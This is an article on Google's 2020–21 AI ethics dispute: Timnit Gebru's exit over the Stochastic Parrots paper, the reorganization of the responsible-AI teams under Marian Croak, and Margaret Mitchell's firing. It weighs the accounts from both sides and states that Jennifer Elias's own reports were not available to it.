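# Jennifer Elias's CNBC reporting on Margaret Mitchell's firing and Google's responsible-AI reorganization

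## Jennifer Elias's coverage and the dispute that preceded it

In February 2021 Google put its "responsible AI" teams, which worked on the fairness and social effects of AI systems, under one executive, Marian Croak. A day later it fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Jennifer Elias, who covers Google for CNBC, reported on both events. Her articles were not available, so this account relies on other outlets' reporting and attributes no specific details to her.

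The dispute began in autumn 2020, when managers told Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a research paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru left in December. Google said she had resigned, but she said the company had fired her. Thousands of people signed a protest letter, and within a week Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review.

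### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed a small ethical AI research group in late 2017. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired feature, gives the fullest account of the group, though much of it relies on Gebru's and Mitchell's memories. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She had co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, and earlier that year had published a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT on commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.

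The team had about a dozen members, including sociologists, anthropologists and computer scientists. It mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted it to change Google's products, and sometimes it did. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to use "he" for engineers. After a team member spoke quietly with an engineer on the project, the developers stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents describing when an algorithm is accurate and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to media customers it had vetted, at a time when Microsoft and Amazon were selling such services for almost any use.

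The team belonged to Google Brain, an AI lab inside Google Research, which Jeff Dean led. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Brain researcher. Megan Kacholia, a vice president, ranked above Bengio and below Dean. Google had several other groups working on AI safeguards, but according to Simonite these had closer ties to the company's business priorities, and the Ethical AI team's work ranged more widely.

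The team's relations with the rest of the company were often poor. In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two others circulated an internal document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. Gebru challenged colleagues openly on race and sex, and one Google researcher, speaking anonymously, told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm". Gebru and Mitchell kept finding that colleagues had left them out of meetings. In September 2020 they learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody from theirs had been invited.

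### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Large language models are programs trained on enormous collections of text to predict words. Google was by then using its model, BERT, in its search engine. That same September Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write about it together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of her team. The slides for a later talk, Bender (2022), *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit all seven contributors.

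In the version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues ran no new experiments but surveyed earlier research and asked whether language models could be too big. They first described how much the models had grown. BERT, in 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

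"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first raises the environmental effects of training language models. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes a computationally intensive automated search for the best model design. A single training run of the basic BERT model was estimated to use about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper also questions who is harmed and who benefits, since people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the effects of a warming climate while companies build the largest models for English.

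They also argued that a huge sample of the web is not a representative one. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the sample less representative. The builders of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and probably lost much of what gay and transgender people write for one another. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

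The title comes from their third argument, that a language model learns which words go together but has no access to what they mean. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and so may trust text that nobody takes responsibility for. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

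Google had a financial stake in this technology. In *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, an analysis for Fortune, Kahn (2020) pointed out that BERT runs best on specialized processors that customers can get only through Google's cloud service, so Google gains when others build on BERT. But Kahn also noted that researchers had already published many of these criticisms, and that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and environmental impact.

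### The order to withdraw, and Gebru's exit

In October 2020 Gebru told Dean about the draft paper, and he replied that the subject was "definitely not my area of expertise" but that he would learn from reading it. The authors submitted it to a conference on fairness and technology. In late November, Kacholia summoned Gebru to a video meeting with a few hours' notice. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others inside the company had found the paper unacceptable, and told her to retract it or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving.

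Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document offered no specific edits. Its unnamed writers thought that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they maintained that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper. She called it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know whom she was answering.

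On Monday, November 30, Kacholia asked for confirmation that the paper would be withdrawn or the Google employees' names removed from it. Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable.

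The second email went to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. Gebru described the order to retract, accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that nobody held leaders accountable and the documents changed nothing. She suggested they look for ways to pressure Google from outside.

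Kacholia replied on the evening of Wednesday, December 2, that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation. She added that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". Her reason, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, was that parts of Gebru's message to "non-management employees" showed behavior "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's access to its systems. She first heard the news from one of her staff, who had written to ask whether she had resigned.

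Gebru wrote on Twitter, in a post that Information Age reproduced, that she "hadn't resigned". She said she had asked for "simple conditions first" and had meant to respond after her vacation. In another post, which TechTarget carried, she said that Dean had fired her over the email to the mailing list. Dean told staff the next morning that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google would "accept and respect her decision to resign".

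The emails support part of each version. Gebru did say she would leave if Google turned her down, but she proposed leaving later, on a date still to be settled. Google ended her job immediately, citing her conduct as the reason for the hurry. That looks more like a dismissal than the word "resignation" suggests.

### Dean's account of the review, and Gebru's

Dean's email to staff, which Platformer also published, is the main statement of Google's case. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper before submission, but that the authors shared this one a day before the deadline. Somebody approved it, he said, and the authors submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. A group from several departments later reviewed it and found that it "ignored too much relevant research". According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out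 later work showing much greater efficiency, and it raised the problem of bias but left out recent methods for reducing it. Dean said that he and Kacholia made the final decision.

Gebru gave her colleagues a different account. She said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before anyone began writing it, and in two months had heard nothing from them except requests for updates. She had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and was planning revisions when she received an order to retract it, with no names attached and no chance to discuss it.

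The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. An author can talk about a paper for months and still file the formal request a day before the deadline, and Dean conceded that the paper had received approval. The real disagreement is over whether late paperwork and missing citations justified an order to withdraw. According to Simonite, many AI researchers thought they didn't, since authors normally address complaints about citations by revising. Reviewers for the conference later accepted the paper, which weakens Dean's case on quality but doesn't show whether the authors followed Google's rules.

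The published text also doesn't settle whether his criticisms were fair. It cites research on shrinking models and saving energy, but it also refers to web pages that the authors consulted in January 2021, so they were still revising after Gebru had left. The paper gives her affiliation as Black in AI. It doesn't list three of the Google contributors as authors, and it lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether".

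Who first objected to the paper, and why, remains unclear. One Google employee with experience of the company's review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected that responsible-AI groups with closer links to the product teams felt Gebru was encroaching on their work. Google attributed the secrecy to managers' fear that she would spread their comments around the company.

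### The protest letter and the promise of a review

Gebru's supporters published an open letter on Thursday, December 3, accusing Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation. They wanted Dean and the others responsible to explain to the Ethical AI team how they had decided to reject the paper, and they wanted the company to explain the decision publicly. They also asked Google Research to commit firmly to academic freedom.

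The list of names grew quickly. By that evening, more than 200 Google employees and a similar number of outsiders had signed (NPR, 2020). By mid-morning on Friday, December 4, the list had more than 1,400 names, nearly 600 of them from Google, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020). On December 9 it had more than 5,300, including over 2,200 Google employees. On December 15 the count was over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people from universities, other companies and civil society (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

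Pichai wrote to the whole company on December 9. He said that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some employees "to question their place at Google", and he apologized for that. He said Google would review what led to her exit and consider how it could have "led a more respectful process". He wrote that a prominent Black woman with immense talent had "left Google unhappily". CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* (2020) noted that he did not call the exit a firing or a resignation.

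Gebru saw "no plans for accountability" in the memo. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020), she described it as an apology for how things had played out, not for what Google had done to her.

On December 16, before the review had finished, Gebru's colleague Alex Hanna sent Pichai and other executives a list of demands on behalf of their team. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) described the list in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, using a copy Bloomberg had obtained. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior position than the one she had lost, commit publicly to academic integrity, and train managers on race. It wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologize to Gebru. It also wanted Kacholia removed from its chain of command, writing, "We have lost trust in her as a leader."

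## The reorganization under Marian Croak

On Thursday, February 18, 2021, two months after the Ethical AI team sent Pichai its demands, Google put the team and nine others under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Bloomberg had first reported the reorganization late the night before. Its initial report, carried by The Star as *Google to reorganise AI teams in wake of researcher's departure* (2021), relied on anonymous sources who expected an announcement as soon as Thursday.

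Google announced the reorganization in a blog post with a six-minute video interview and confirmed it to staff at a meeting the same day. The program manager Hejazi Moghadam (2021), who interviewed Croak, wrote in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* that Croak had created and would lead a new center within Google Research, the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise.

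### Ten teams and a shorter chain of command

Google confirmed the figure of ten teams to Reuters, whose story Business Today ran as *Google names executive to monitor responsible AI research after staff unrest*. Croak received the Ethical AI team, a dozen scientists who studied AI ethics, along with teams working on accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms. A source told Grant and Bass (2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*) that the fairness staff included specialists in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, as well as engineers who built fairness products. In March a Google spokesperson put the total at about 100 researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. The Ethical AI team made up roughly an eighth of that total.

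Sources differ on how many teams were combined. Tulsee Doshi, the new organization's head of product, mentioned five or six original teams in an interview for Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022), though she may have grouped them differently. The Center of Expertise also didn't include everyone at Google who worked on responsible AI. Croak got most of the relevant teams, according to Bloomberg's April 2021 investigation, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, but a Google spokesman told the same reporters that the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI". Doshi said related product, legal and policy teams were outside the organization.

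Before the reorganization, the team's leads reported to Dean through Bengio and Kacholia. Afterward, the team reported to Croak, who reported to Dean. This removed both former managers from the chain and made it one level shorter.

In a December letter, the team asked Google to remove Kacholia from its management chain. *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020) reported that the team made this request because she had allegedly left Gebru's boss out of the decision to fire Gebru. Bengio, who was that boss, wrote on Facebook that month that he was stunned nobody had consulted him. The letter, in the copy VentureBeat obtained, also asked that Bengio remain the team's direct manager. Google removed Kacholia from the management chain, but it also removed Bengio as the team's direct manager.

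Croak explained the change at a staff meeting on Friday, February 19. According to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*, she told employees that Google wanted management that could focus fully on this area, which had been only a small part of what Bengio supported. The Ethical AI team was indeed a small part of his work, since it had about a dozen people and he managed hundreds, but that doesn't explain why Google disregarded the team's explicit wish to keep him. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, described the change as a cut to his responsibilities. Bengio resigned in April.

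### Croak's career and her part in the dispute

Before taking the job, Croak had worked as an engineer and managed very large systems. She studied social psychology and quantitative analysis in graduate school and wrote her dissertation on the social factors behind altruism and bias between groups. She then spent three decades at Bell Labs and AT&T, where she worked on voice over IP, the technology that carries phone calls over the internet. She also invented a way to donate to charity by text message, which Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021) connects with Hurricane Katrina. She holds more than 200 patents.

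Croak retired from AT&T as a senior vice president and joined Google in 2014. According to her Google biography, *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, she ran site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running, for the advertising business, YouTube and Google's internal corporate systems. She also worked on bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railroads. Nothing in this record was closer to the Ethical AI team's subject than her dissertation, but she had a good deal of experience getting large groups of engineers to work together.

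Croak, who is Black, was also already involved in the dispute. A few days after Gebru's exit, she moderated a meeting between Dean and Kacholia and a group of researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network, an employee group. Reuters described her as one of several executives trying to find a way forward between staff and management. Gebru said she had admired Croak and "even confided in" her. The company may have seen Croak as a natural mediator because of this history. In a post quoted by the Taipei Times (2021), Gebru called the December meeting "Megan & Jeff's gaslighting session" and faulted Croak for hosting it.

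### What Croak said the center was for

In the interview, Croak said she wanted researchers and applied engineers to produce frameworks, software and best practices, so that Google could "proudly say that our systems are behaving in responsible ways". She said research should inform the engineering, and Google should share it with the outside world. She promised to support pure research as well as applied.

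Her most concrete plan was a "critical assessment" of every AI system Google had deployed or was designing, to find out "where the gaps are". The center would then work with the company's product divisions to reduce possible harms. She named self-driving cars and disease diagnosis as areas it might take up. VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation* pointed out that she did not mention large language models, the subject of the Stochastic Parrots paper. Neither the post nor the video mentioned Gebru or Mitchell.

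Croak's comments about conflict drew the most attention. She said responsible AI was a new field, most institutions had adopted principles only in the previous five years, and people disagreed about what those principles meant. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She called the conflict "polarizing at times" and wanted people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way, perhaps, than we're having it now".

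Croak was right that researchers dispute what fairness means. But the quarrel that had led to her appointment was about who may stop a Google researcher from publishing, whether those people must give their names and reasons, and how the company treats employees who complain. Agreeing on a definition of fairness would not have settled any of this. Because Gebru had lost her job after sending an angry email, a call for diplomacy from the new head of her old team could easily sound like a judgment on her. Croak was more direct in private, telling staff at Thursday's meeting that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate.

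Croak also compared the reorganization to her work on internet telephony. She said AT&T had to combine "very contentious" teams, some of them fast-moving internet specialists and others slow and methodical, and that they eventually built a system that handled billions of calls. The comparison supports merging groups that share a goal but differ over methods. It fits the ten teams' relations with one another better than it fits the Ethical AI team's relations with its managers, who had disagreed with the team about whether a paper should be published at all.

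### The case for putting the teams together

Google argued in February, mostly on practical grounds, that this work needs many kinds of specialists and a leader who works on nothing else. Doshi made a fuller case to Tech Brew a year later, saying that a single organization had given the work more structure and more visibility to senior executives, and that the teams now set goals together and talked to one another more. As an example, she said staff could now build infrastructure that produced the Ethical AI team's model cards more automatically across the company.

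Consolidation had some support from outside management. A person familiar with the matter told VentureBeat that it made sense to bring Google's many fairness efforts under one leader, and that people at the company had discussed doing so before Gebru's exit. The Ethical AI team's history also supports the idea, since a common boss would at least have had a reason to notice the team's absence from the September 2020 meeting on language models. Eidelson and Bergen reported that the team had written in December that it needed "swift and structural changes", though it plainly meant different changes.

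### How the team found out

Several members of the Ethical AI team learned from Bloomberg's story that they had a new leader. *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher's controversial departure*, a syndicated CNN report on KTVZ, quotes an anonymous employee who confirmed this and called morale in the group "pretty low". Silicon Republic quoted another who complained of being among "the last to know about a massive reorganisation". Alex Hanna, who had sent the December letter on the team's behalf, called the news "a betrayal". She said Google had acted behind the team's back and not addressed its demands.

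Mitchell, still formally the team's co-lead, found out the same way. Google had suspended her access to its systems in January while it investigated her. "And this is how I find out," she wrote on Twitter above a link to the story. Android Central's *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams will* reproduced the post. She said she was glad "for all the trust they've rebuilt" and that she seemed to have been "completely erased" and her team "taken". The line about trust was a sarcastic reference to the December letter, which had set out what Google must do to "rebuild trust" with the team, according to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends demands to*.

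In Google's defense, the plan reached the press through a leak the day before the staff meeting. Without the leak, the team might have heard from its managers first. But by Wednesday night Google had already picked the executive and decided which teams she would get. Even an orderly announcement on Thursday morning would have given the Ethical AI team a finished decision about its own management, a subject on which it had written to the chief executive. A Google spokeswoman had nothing to add to the blog post when CNN asked about the appointment. On Friday, VentureBeat asked a spokesperson what Google had done to meet the team's demands for restoring trust and got no details.

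The objection to the process is well founded regardless of the leak. Several people made the complaint independently, in public and in private, and Google did not say it had consulted them.

Gebru objected partly to the process, but more to what the appointment meant. On Wednesday night she wrote that Google was announcing a new organization under a Black woman "as if we're all interchangeable", while doing nothing to acknowledge or repair the harm to her and her team. In another post she said the company was trying to "neutralize one Black woman with another". In a statement to reporters, she called Croak "a highly accomplished trailblazing scientist" and said it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done.

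No public evidence can confirm or refute Gebru's accusation about Google's motive, and Croak's record gave the company ordinary reasons to choose her. The accusation that Google had failed to acknowledge the harm is easier to check. Google's public announcement didn't mention Gebru, and Croak expressed sympathy only to employees. Gebru had already rejected Pichai's December apology as evasive.

### Whether the new structure changed anything

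The most obvious objection to the structure was that Dean kept authority over the ethics teams. Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) noted that the teams' new leader would report directly to him. Dean had said that he and Kacholia made the final decision on the Stochastic Parrots paper. The reorganization removed Kacholia's authority over the team but kept Dean's, with one fewer manager between him and the team. He stayed at Google until 2026, when he left to found a startup, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

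In its December letter, the team had warned that companies sometimes use reorganizations to move workers who have organized or spoken up into "new roles and managerial relationships". The loss of Bengio fits that description. The rest of the plan fits it less well, because Google moved ten teams, most of which had no part in the dispute, and had considered a merger beforehand, according to a single anonymous source. Google seems more likely to have planned to bring the teams together than to break up one of them, even if the dispute determined the timing and who lost a job in the reorganization.

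Other critics doubted that the Center of Expertise would have the money or the power to do what Croak described. One person told VentureBeat that Google could merge the teams if it liked, but asked whether it would also pay for more staff to do the work inside its products. This person said the fairness teams were already overworked and were tiny compared with the products they were supposed to examine.

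Interviews that Tech Brew published in June 2022 support part of this. Hanna, who had left by then, said that the remit of the responsible-AI teams had not grown. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the organization, said that Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to get an ethics review from it. He said its staff had to persuade product teams that the work would improve their products, and that teams could go ahead without them if they weren't persuaded. If he was right, Croak's "critical assessment" of all Google's AI systems depended on the cooperation of the people who built them. Dylan Baker, an engineer who had also left the Ethical AI team, said that whatever Google did on paper, "it's not changing the power dynamics at all".

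Hanna and Baker had gone to work for Gebru's new research institute, and Doshi was describing an organization she helped run, so neither side was neutral. Lemoine is harder to place because Google had just put him on leave, yet he thought the company was "heading in the right direction" and said some teams, including YouTube's, actively asked for ethics reviews. Bloomberg had found a similar division in April 2021, when members of the Ethical AI team were despondent but some other responsible-AI researchers were more hopeful about their prospects.

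None of this makes the merger itself a mistake. Even before February 2021, the Ethical AI team had no formal power over products and depended on quiet conversations and friendly engineers. The structural criticism that holds up is that Google rearranged the teams without giving them that power, and took away a manager they trusted in the process. The merger could still have brought the better coordination and shared tools that Doshi described.

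In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

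## The firing of Margaret Mitchell

Mitchell had been locked out of her work email and calendar for about a month when she learned from a news story that her team had a new boss. Google had been investigating her since January. It fired her on Friday, February 19, 2021, the day after it announced Croak's appointment. Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) quoted an unnamed source who said Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru.

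### The account lockout

Mitchell had criticized Google publicly and internally after Gebru's exit. In an email to the company shortly before the investigation began, she called Gebru's firing "a really, really, really terrible decision", according to VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell*. She had also joined the Alphabet Workers Union, which employees of Google and its parent company had formed that month.

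In a statement to reporters about the lockout, Google said that "yesterday" its systems had detected an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts", and that it had explained this to the employee "earlier today". Exfiltrating files means moving them out of a company's systems without permission. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, quoted the statement before 8 a.m. New York time on Wednesday, January 20, so "today" was almost certainly Tuesday, which puts the detection on Monday, January 18. According to *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard, the investigation began on January 19.

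Google said the lock was automatic, and that its security systems suspend an account when a problem with the login details puts it at risk or when someone's activity triggers a rule on handling sensitive data. It said the investigation was part of "standard procedures".

Gebru broke the news of the lockout on Tuesday, when she posted that Mitchell's corporate email seemed not to be working. The same day, Mitchell mocked Pichai's plan to meet the leaders of historically Black colleges. She wrote on Twitter that a company that had harmed Black women could try to undo the damage, or it could "try to find more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)". Axios reported the post alongside the lockout, but the planned meeting became news only on Tuesday, according to VentureBeat's *Google targets AI ethics lead Margaret Mitchell after firing Timnit Gebru*. If Google's date for the detection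 is right, the post came a day too late to have caused the lockout, though the timing doesn't rule out her earlier criticism as a cause.

On January 20, the Alphabet Workers Union called the lockout retaliation. In its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), the union objected that Google normally refuses to discuss personnel matters, yet had "attempted to tarnish her reputation" with claims it was still investigating. The union didn't say whether Mitchell had moved any files.

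Mitchell confirmed to CNN that she was on administrative leave. Most reports describe a five-week suspension, although January 19 to February 19 is only 31 days. These were probably working weeks, since Mitchell wrote "End of week 5" on the day Google fired her.

### The dismissal

Mitchell was still an employee on February 19 when Google declined to tell Axios anything new about her status. Google fired her within hours. It sent the notice to her personal email address, according to a post by Gebru that The National (2021) reproduced. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she was "in too much pain to articulate much of anything useful" and added "I'm fired" a minute later.

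Research director Zoubin Ghahramani and a company lawyer told the Ethical AI team about Mitchell's firing in a meeting called at short notice. A person familiar with the meeting told Reuters that they gave little explanation. Google said in a public statement that a review of "this manager's conduct" had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the exfiltration of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". It added that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action.

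Alex Hanna accused Google of running a "smear campaign" against Mitchell and Gebru, and the company declined to comment on the accusation. Mitchell told VentureBeat only that she was "confused and hurting". She later wrote on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her lawyers said much the same in a press release.

### What Mitchell was doing with the files

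Axios's source said in January that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. After the dismissal, Kahn (2021) attributed much the same account to Mitchell herself in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Sources inside Google gave Simonite a slightly different account, saying her script retrieved notes she had kept in her corporate Gmail account about allegedly discriminatory incidents.

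None of this contradicts Google's main accusation. Mitchell could have been gathering evidence about Gebru's treatment and breaking Google's security rules at the same time. A script that copied emails in bulk from a research manager's mailbox would pick up plenty of confidential material. Even a narrower search for her own notes could have collected private information about colleagues, because notes about discrimination name the people involved.

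The versions of events are harder to reconcile on where the files went. Searching a mailbox doesn't require sending anything out of it, and the descriptions of Mitchell's script don't mention outside accounts, but Google said in January that several were involved. It did not say whose they were. Copies sent to Mitchell's personal email would be a much less serious breach than copies sent to strangers, and copies sent to a lawyer would be different from both.

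Google's accusation also changed between January and February. In January, Google gave a rough number of files and mentioned external accounts. In February, it dropped both details and described the files' contents for the first time. It also said the violations "included" exfiltration, which implies there were others, but it never named them. Google did not publish a list of the files or a report by its investigators, and it did not identify the members of the review committee or give their reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether "business-sensitive documents" meant product plans or routine email.

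### The end of the Gebru review and Dean's apology

Hours before it fired Mitchell, Google told employees it had finished the review of Gebru's exit that Pichai promised in December. Its legal team had worked on it with outside lawyers. The company declined to say what they found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021).

Dean sent staff a memo saying that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry. He acknowledged what Gebru's exit had meant to women in technology and to Black employees, and regretted that it had led some people to question their place at the company. He apologized for how Google had handled her exit but did not revisit the decision itself. The National noted that he did not apologize to Gebru directly.

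Dean announced several changes in the same memo:

- Google would judge executives at vice-president level and above partly on diversity and inclusion. Axios reported that this would affect their pay, while CNN's report, published as KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, mentioned only their performance evaluations.
- It would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.
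- Human resources staff would review "sensitive" employee exits.
- It would simplify the process for publishing research and clarify the rules for sensitive subjects.

Simonite suggested that Google, by introducing the new evaluations, might be quietly conceding Gebru's December complaint about unaccountable leaders. Gebru wrote that Google now planned to do some of what she had presumably lost her job for requesting, but "without holding anyone accountable for their actions". An anonymous employee told CNN that the memo was "a non-apology" and "vague and hand-wavey".

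The promise about sensitive exits looked odd by the end of the day. Google didn't say whether human resources had reviewed Mitchell's dismissal under the new procedure, but her team heard about it at a hastily called meeting and got little explanation. The company may have had no gentle way to fire someone for a security breach, but it chose the date, and announcing the dismissal on the day of the apology made the apology much less likely to persuade her colleagues.

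At a staff meeting that Friday, Dean said he took "some amount of responsibility" for the loss of trust, and that the Ethical AI team "feels sort of aggrieved" by the order to retract the Stochastic Parrots paper and by later events. He said he had not meant the reorganization to "punish anyone".

### New rules for sensitive research

Much of the meeting concerned how Google reviews its scientists' papers. In 2020 the company had added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", including China, the oil industry, Covid-19, insurance and bias in Google's own services. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story, quoted an internal page stating that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, legal or reputational problems. Mitchell had warned publicly that the policy could lead to censorship.

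Reuters obtained a recording of the meeting and described it in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (BusinessLIVE, 2021). Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Ghahramani to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, Google Research's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire that would assess a project's risks and help authors through the review. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and she expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Johnson also announced that a consulting firm would audit the organization for racial equity.

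On February 8, Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about changes that Google's lawyers had required to a paper he co-wrote on how language models can leak their training data. He said the lawyers had replaced "dangers" with "risks" and "concerns" with "considerations", and had deleted references to Google's technology. He called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

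With a questionnaire, authors would learn earlier which papers were likely to face objections, but they would not necessarily have more freedom. A Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal specialists. People with objections like those to Gebru's paper might raise them sooner and more openly under the new system, but they would still have a say.

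Dean also criticized the Stochastic Parrots paper again. He told staff that Google wanted research on subjects such as the environmental costs of technology, but that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and ignore more accurate figures. Gebru defended the citation, telling Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. Mitchell said through her attorney that she was disappointed by Dean's remarks and that the company had ordered her name removed from the paper.

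### Whether the violations were a pretext

Some of Google's critics suspect that the company used the files as an excuse to fire Mitchell. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) propose building AI systems from material that people contribute willingly, and use Google as a case study of profit competing with ethics. They report the company's stated reasons for firing Mitchell, then write that the timing might lead one to suspect Google "went looking" for a justification. They make this suggestion only once and offer no evidence beyond the timing.

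The timing is suggestive. Google ended Gebru's employment on December 2 and Mitchell's eleven weeks later. Both led the same small team and lost their jobs after criticizing management, and Google cited their conduct as managers both times.

But Gebru's exit also gave Mitchell her reason to search her mailbox, so an alarm set off by that search would have come soon after Gebru left even if Google had treated Mitchell fairly. The dates alone can't show whether the company was reacting to the files or to the criticism.

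"Went looking" also doesn't fit well with how the case began. Accounts attributed to Mitchell, to an unnamed source and to people inside Google all describe automated software going through her email, which an alarm could have detected. It is more plausible that Mitchell broke a rule and Google punished her more harshly than it would have punished an employee it liked. Hanna made a similar charge on the day of the firing, when she wrote that Google was "a breeding ground to abusers" but dismissed people who defended their friends against discrimination. The National took this to mean former executives accused of sexual misconduct, one of whom had received $90 million in severance, according to a New York Times report that Simonite cites. The comparison is damning, but it is little evidence of how Google treats employees who move files out of its systems.

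Based on its statements, Google could reply that an automatic system locked the account, that the company followed standard procedures, and that several people reviewed the case before recommending discipline. It could add that it had a duty to the employees whose private data it said Mitchell took. This last point is the strongest, because a good reason for collecting evidence would not by itself entitle a manager to send colleagues' private information outside the company, if that is what she did.

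The review process is less reassuring, because Google never said whether the investigators and committee members were independent of the executives Mitchell had criticized. Before the investigation had properly begun, Google had also told the press that an account had exfiltrated thousands of files, so clearing her would have been embarrassing. In the company's defense, Gebru had already made the lockout public and reporters were asking about it.

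Google has not published any of the internal records that could settle most of this. Security logs would show which rule locked the account and when, what left the company, and who received it. Managers' messages from December and early January would show whether anyone had discussed removing Mitchell before the alarm. A record of what happened to other employees who broke the same rule would be the most useful. The case for pretext would be strong if Google usually gave them a warning, and very weak if it usually fired them.

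## Departures, distrust and the team's standing inside Google

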